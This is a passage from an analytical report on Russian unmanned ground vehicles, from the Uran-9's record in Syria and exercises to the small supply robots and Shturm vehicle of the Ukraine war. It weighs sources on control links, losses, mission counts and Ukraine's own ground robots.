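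In Syria the sensors could not detect and identify targets more than two kilometres away, so the operators at Mulino apparently hit targets that the earlier vehicles could not have seen. Better cameras would explain this, but the accounts of the exercise mention other equipment instead. Military Technology describes a sensor that detects the sights of enemy vehicles, and according to TASS a laser system called Karyer supported the robots by finding and suppressing optical devices. Such equipment can pick up the reflection from a lens at a distance where a camera shows only a blur. The OCH-4 station was supposed to do this in Syria and failed, so a working device would be real progress, although the operator would still not know whose lens it had detected.

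The operators may also have known where to look. According to Military Technology, Zapad exercises chiefly test senior commanders and their staffs, and much of the tactical training is "scripted and rehearsed". Soldiers on a range also do not need to tell enemy vehicles from friendly or civilian ones, a task Anisimov had named as a general weakness of UGVs. The reported hits could therefore have happened even if the cameras still identified targets only out to two kilometres. If the ministry's account is accurate, the hits show that an operator can launch an Ataka from the vehicle and hit a distant target in good conditions, which Anisimov had never disputed.

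The control distance is a little more informative. At Zapad the operators worked from 1.5 kilometres away, three to five times as far as in Syria and half the advertised maximum. But the link needed a clear line of sight, and Anisimov's figure for Syria was for built-up areas. The old link might also have reached 1.5 kilometres across an open range. Military Technology said that even this distance would probably not keep the operators alive in a war, and that it was unclear whether the main problems of UGVs had been solved.

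None of the published accounts of Vostok-2018, the state trials or Zapad-2021 describes a test that repeated the Syrian conditions. Such a test would have put the vehicles among buildings and counted how often operators lost control in a known number of hours. The ministry could have held one on any training ground with a mock town, and could have added jamming. Defense Mirror reports that the Uran-9 has protection against electronic warfare but cites no test. The reports on Zapad do not give the number of shots or misses, and all their facts about the shooting come from the ministry.

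The army itself had not decided how many Uran-9s to buy. Salyukov said in October 2021 that large-scale trials, due to run through 2022, would determine the number. Bendett told Janes that the ministry was discussing whether to treat the vehicle as fully expendable, and would have to find a role in which losing something "rather expensive" did not hurt the budget. The expense was also a problem for the wider plan, since Marcinek and Han found that Russian strategists valued robots partly because they were supposed to be cheap. Anisimov's advice to use UGVs in one-time attacks makes sense only if the army can afford to lose them. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and there has been no verified combat use of the Uran-9 in that war.

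## What the war in Ukraine has shown about Russian ground robots

### The Uran-9 since 2022

In October 2025, more than three and a half years after the invasion, Defence Blog reported that nobody had verified any combat use of the Uran-9 in Ukraine (Kohanets, *From Hype to Humiliation*). The vehicle also had no known foreign buyer. Myanmar's military leaders had watched demonstrations in Russia over several years, but no public contract followed.

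A later and more thorough source, StateWatch's *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України* (2026), also found that the Uran-9 had never appeared on the front line. StateWatch is a Kyiv think tank, and its survey of Russian ground robots is based mainly on Russian media, social networks and company registers. Khomenko's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots* cites StateWatch for the claim that the Uran-9 is now in use at the front, but StateWatch wrote the opposite.

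The lack of Uran-9 sightings is stronger evidence that the vehicle was not used in Ukraine than it was in Syria, because both armies in Ukraine constantly film the front from the air. StateWatch counted at least 20 types of Russian UGV in combat there, some of them made in small batches, and a 12-tonne vehicle with a cannon would be hard to miss. Russia has almost certainly not used the Uran-9 regularly in Ukraine, although the lack of sightings does not show how well it would have fought.

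Other prewar combat robots are also missing from the war. StateWatch found no recorded use of the Nerekhta against Ukraine and no public confirmation that the Platform-M had been used there. In early 2023, Russian state media announced that a volunteer organisation would test another robot, the Marker, in the Donbas. Dmitry Rogozin, who had promoted the Marker, said in December 2024 that the military had lost interest in it at the demonstration stage. Russia has used the Uran-6 in the war, but only to clear mines.

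StateWatch blames the absence of combat robots at the start of the invasion on poor design and a lack of autonomy. It adds that the developer of the Uran series was accused of embezzling development money. Price was probably another reason. According to StateWatch, a Uran-9 costs about 30 million roubles to make, while the chassis of the Kurier, now the most common Russian UGV at the front, costs about one million.

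### Small, cheap robots

Russia began using UGVs in Ukraine in 2023, in isolated experiments. Early attempts at combat went badly. In March 2024, Forbes described an attack near Bakhmut by at least two small tracked robots with grenade launchers. Charter 97 republished the article as *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*.

The Kurier, which first appeared around the same time, can carry up to 200 kilograms of supplies, evacuate a wounded soldier, lay mines or mount a machine gun. *Robots in arms*, an article by the independent Russian outlet The Insider, says it draws on experience with the Uran robots in Syria. This would support the view of Allik and colleagues that Russia learned from its failures, but StateWatch traces the Kurier to engineers from Buryatia backed by military bloggers and does not mention whether they learned anything from the Uran-9.

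The demand for such vehicles came from the kill zone, a strip reaching 10 to 15 kilometres from the line of contact where aerial drones watch and attack almost anything that moves. Trucks cannot safely cross it, so soldiers had been carrying ammunition and water on foot.

In April 2025 Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defence minister, said that the army had received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025. It is uncertain whether Russia met this plan, and a year later StateWatch still put production at hundreds a year. StateWatch found that all the models in use remain remotely controlled.

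Counts of ground robot losses vary widely. By 1 April 2026, according to The Insider, two websites that count losses from published photographs and videos had recorded at least 71 Russian ground robots and 207 Ukrainian ones. These counts miss many losses. In late 2025, the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore said that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). At that rate, the brigade would lose 207 robots in 41 to 104 days.

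Ukraine's claims are far higher. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that figure but notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally for the whole war was only 3,213 on 23 November. One year's losses cannot exceed the total for the war, so the larger number probably includes damaged robots or repeated hits on the same one. Even the lower count would mean that Russia had built more than a thousand UGVs a year since 2024, which is above StateWatch's estimate, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in reporting high numbers.

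### The claim of 90 percent

Russian UGVs seem to be used mainly for supply, but the evidence is less clear than for Ukraine. StateWatch's introduction lists attack, reconnaissance and escorting assault groups as the most common uses, while a later passage says both armies turned to UGVs chiefly for supply and evacuation. StateWatch gives no count of Russian missions by type.

*Железные пехотинцы* (2026), an October article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, claims that ground robots carry out up to 90 percent of supply tasks on some sectors of the front, but does not name the sectors. The figure is possible, since a Ukrainian corps reported about the same share for parts of the Pokrovsk sector, according to The Insider. But it cannot be applied to the whole front. StateWatch cites an estimate that ground robots account for about 0.2 percent of all logistics, but does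 not make clear which side this covers. The two figures could both be right, since ground robots usually carry goods only over the last few kilometres.

Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone development centre, admitted in the first half of 2026 that Russian use of ground robots had declined while Ukraine's was growing. His admission counts against the newspaper's boast and deserves more weight because it was embarrassing to his own side. Russian use may have recovered by October. But in November, Ukraine said that its attacks on the robots were forcing Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again.

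### Keeping control of the vehicle

Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that Russian operators now control ground robots by fibre-optic cable or the cellular network as well as by radio, the kind of link that often failed in Syria.

A fibre-optic cable carries the signal through a strand of glass, so jamming does not affect it. But the cable can break, and a robot on a long supply route has to drag or unwind it across ground full of wreckage and shell craters. Cellular control needs no cable, but it does need a working phone network near the fighting.

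Radio leaves the vehicle free to move, and its advertised range has grown. StateWatch lists 3 to 10 kilometres for the Kurier and 4 for another model, the Varan. These figures are specifications, like the 3 kilometres once advertised for the Uran-9, and the range under jamming or in a town could be much shorter. To get signals around obstacles, the heavier Impuls-M uses a mesh network, in which each radio relays signals for the others. Russian troops also use small Mavic drones as relays, but Kyrylo Mykhailov, a military expert quoted by The Insider, points out that Ukrainian interceptor drones can attack them.

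For a time Starlink, the American satellite internet service, gave Russian units a better way to control their robots. In internal documents cited by StateWatch, the Russian army praised the stable control it provided. In February 2026 a block on unregistered terminals in Ukraine cut most of these units off, and they went back to radio. Chadayev said that robots then regularly lost their signal in any low-lying terrain. The Insider reports that some operators had to stay with the vehicle.

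Software can help when a robot loses its control link. Rossiyskaya Gazeta says current robots can return to a set point or continue along a programmed route, and StateWatch reports that the Impuls-M has a return function. The Uran-9 already had a limited ability to follow a programmed path. In March 2026 a Moscow military academy patented a robot that would use a neural network to return to base. A supply robot with a working return function might survive an outage like the two in Syria that lasted up to an hour and a half.

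These functions automate only movement, so they are of little use in a firefight. They also require the vehicle to determine its position. Bidochko lists navigation without GPS among developers' current priorities, along with the ability to continue or return after losing the link. Neither ability will bring back a vehicle stuck in a crater. StateWatch concluded in April 2026 that the control link was still the most critical weakness of Russian ground robots, because ordinary radio is easy to jam.

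Much smaller vehicles still have some of the Uran-9's other problems. The same army documents list very poor thermal cameras, tracks that clog and break, and robots standing idle for lack of working parts. They also include praise for the daytime cameras and the motors, so they do not seem to be a general attack on the machines.

Cheap vehicles should make such faults easier to accept, but Chadayev said that commanders were afraid of losing slow, expensive equipment. The Insider concludes that a commander finds it easier to risk a soldier than a robot, even though, by its calculation, the Russian state pays a dead soldier's family enough to buy 15 to 17 Kurier chassis. If so, the army still has not settled whether a vehicle like the Uran-9 can be expendable, which it was debating in 2021.

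### The Shturm and the Unmanned Systems Forces

Russia is still pursuing heavy combat robots. In autumn 2026 it used the Shturm, an unmanned assault vehicle on the chassis of a T-72B3M tank, in the Center-2026 exercise at the Chebarkul range in the Urals. *Робот с непробиваемой броней* (2026), a Military Watch Magazine article translated by the Russian state outlet InoSMI, reports that the vehicles gave fire support to assault units. The tank maker Uralvagonzavod began the project in 2018. The basic version has a shortened 125 mm gun, which is easier to turn between buildings, and a bulldozer blade for clearing obstacles.

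Three operators control the Shturm remotely, acting as commander, gunner and driver. They use control handles, virtual-reality headsets and tablets in a separate vehicle that is also built on a tank chassis. An ordinary T-72 also has a crew of three, so the system moves soldiers out of the leading tank but does not reduce their number. The control vehicle's tank chassis should protect the operators better than the Uran-9's control truck does.

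The vehicles communicate over several channels, a design meant to resist jamming. The account comes largely from the Defence Ministry and doesn't include the control distance, the number of lost connections or the results of any jamming test. Like Zapad-2021, the exercise shows that the army can operate the vehicle on a range, but it is not evidence of combat use.

Russia has changed its organisation more than its heavy vehicles. In 2025 it created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence put the branch's strength at about 101,000 people in early April 2026, with plans for 165,500 by the end of the year. These figures do not separate the crews of aerial drones from those of ground robots.

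### The unmanned share of Russian equipment

None of these numbers can be compared directly with the 30 percent of equipment that was supposed to be robotic by 2025. If Belousov's plan was met, Russia received a few thousand UGVs in 2024 and 2025 together, but deliveries are a poor guide to how many an army has at any one time. Near Pokrovsk, a Ukrainian supply robot survived an average of two trips, according to The Insider. If Russian robots last about as long, an army that receives 3,000 of them in a year may have only a few hundred in working order. Most Russian models are also light cargo platforms that can be fitted with a weapon, so it is debatable whether they should count as combat vehicles.

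The result would be very different if the count included aircraft. StateWatch contrasts hundreds of ground robots a year with tens of thousands of aerial drones, so any high unmanned share of "all equipment" would come almost entirely from drones and would be very weak evidence about robotized ground forces.

Ukraine has its own 30 percent goal, which differs from Russia's goal for equipment. The Insider reports that Ukraine plans to replace up to 30 percent of its personnel on the hardest sections of the front with robots by the end of 2026.

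### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine has shown how much remotely controlled UGVs can do when an army uses them in large numbers. Bidochko reports more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. This appears to be the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count of supply and evacuation missions since January, so it probably includes no combat missions. The ministry's monthly figures, given in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), add up to about 86,000 for January to July, and the first 20 days of August would bring the total to roughly 102,000.

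By the end of October the total had reached about 171,000 missions, and the monthly number had more than quadrupled, from 7,511 in January to 31,398. Ukrainian units record the missions in a battle-management system called Delta, and specialists check them, which makes the count more reliable than an official claim alone. However, units earn points for each verified mission and can exchange the points for equipment, so some of the growth may come from more careful reporting.

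The count also leaves out many failures. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. In one case, six robots were destroyed on the way to a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. The seventh brought him out on a 64-kilometre journey. An army can accept such losses if the robots are cheap and the alternative is to send more people.

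Estimates of how much of the work is combat differ. Bidochko's figure of 2 percent covers only the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 19 missions in 20 were for supply or evacuation, and she does not say for what period. In The Insider, Major Volodymyr Rovensky of the Ukrainian army's unmanned systems command gave a very different breakdown of all missions: 47 percent supply and evacuation, about 25 percent engineering, and the rest combat and special tasks.

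Rovensky's breakdown leaves a remainder of about 28 percent. His shares would imply around 6,600 combat and special missions in April 2026, when Ukraine recorded 11,028 supply and evacuation missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports only "dozens" of assault missions so far. Much of the gap could come from definitions, since special tasks may include electronic warfare or launching aerial drones. Direct attacks on enemy positions are clearly rare, but 2 percent is not a reliable national figure for combat missions.

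The best-known combat mission involved a Droid TW 12.7, a UGV with a machine gun, which reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* attributes the claim to Ukrainian army officials and describes the vehicle as remote-controlled, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The Insider reports that operators sent it out each morning to cover a village crossroads and brought it back each evening. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because in The Insider's version the robot was not at its post at night. The robot did not fight for 45 days by itself in either account, but it let soldiers guard the crossroads from a distance, and The Insider reports that Russian forces never got through.

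Ukraine has also attacked with robots. In the summer of 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent two ground robots loaded with explosives, together with aerial drones, against a fortified Russian shelter in the Kharkiv region. The first robot blew up the entrance, and the soldiers inside surrendered as the second approached. Ukrainian infantry waited about five kilometres away and then occupied the shelter. Anisimov had recommended a similar role for UGVs in 2018, a single attack on a fixed position with other troops available. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the first capture of a position by aerial drones and ground robots without infantry.

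A much larger attack failed in November 2026. Russian sources reported that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others with explosives (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). No soldiers went with them. Russian drones, apparently aerial ones, defeated the attack, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

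Even in Ukraine, operators still make most decisions. UNITED24 Media calls a UGV with a gun turret a "remotely operated assault unit", and Bidochko writes that most systems sold as autonomous only follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles. She also quotes the head of the company Ark Robotics, who estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. His estimate covers more than ground robots. Each additional drone still generally needs another operator, according to Bidochko, so a larger fleet needs more trained people.
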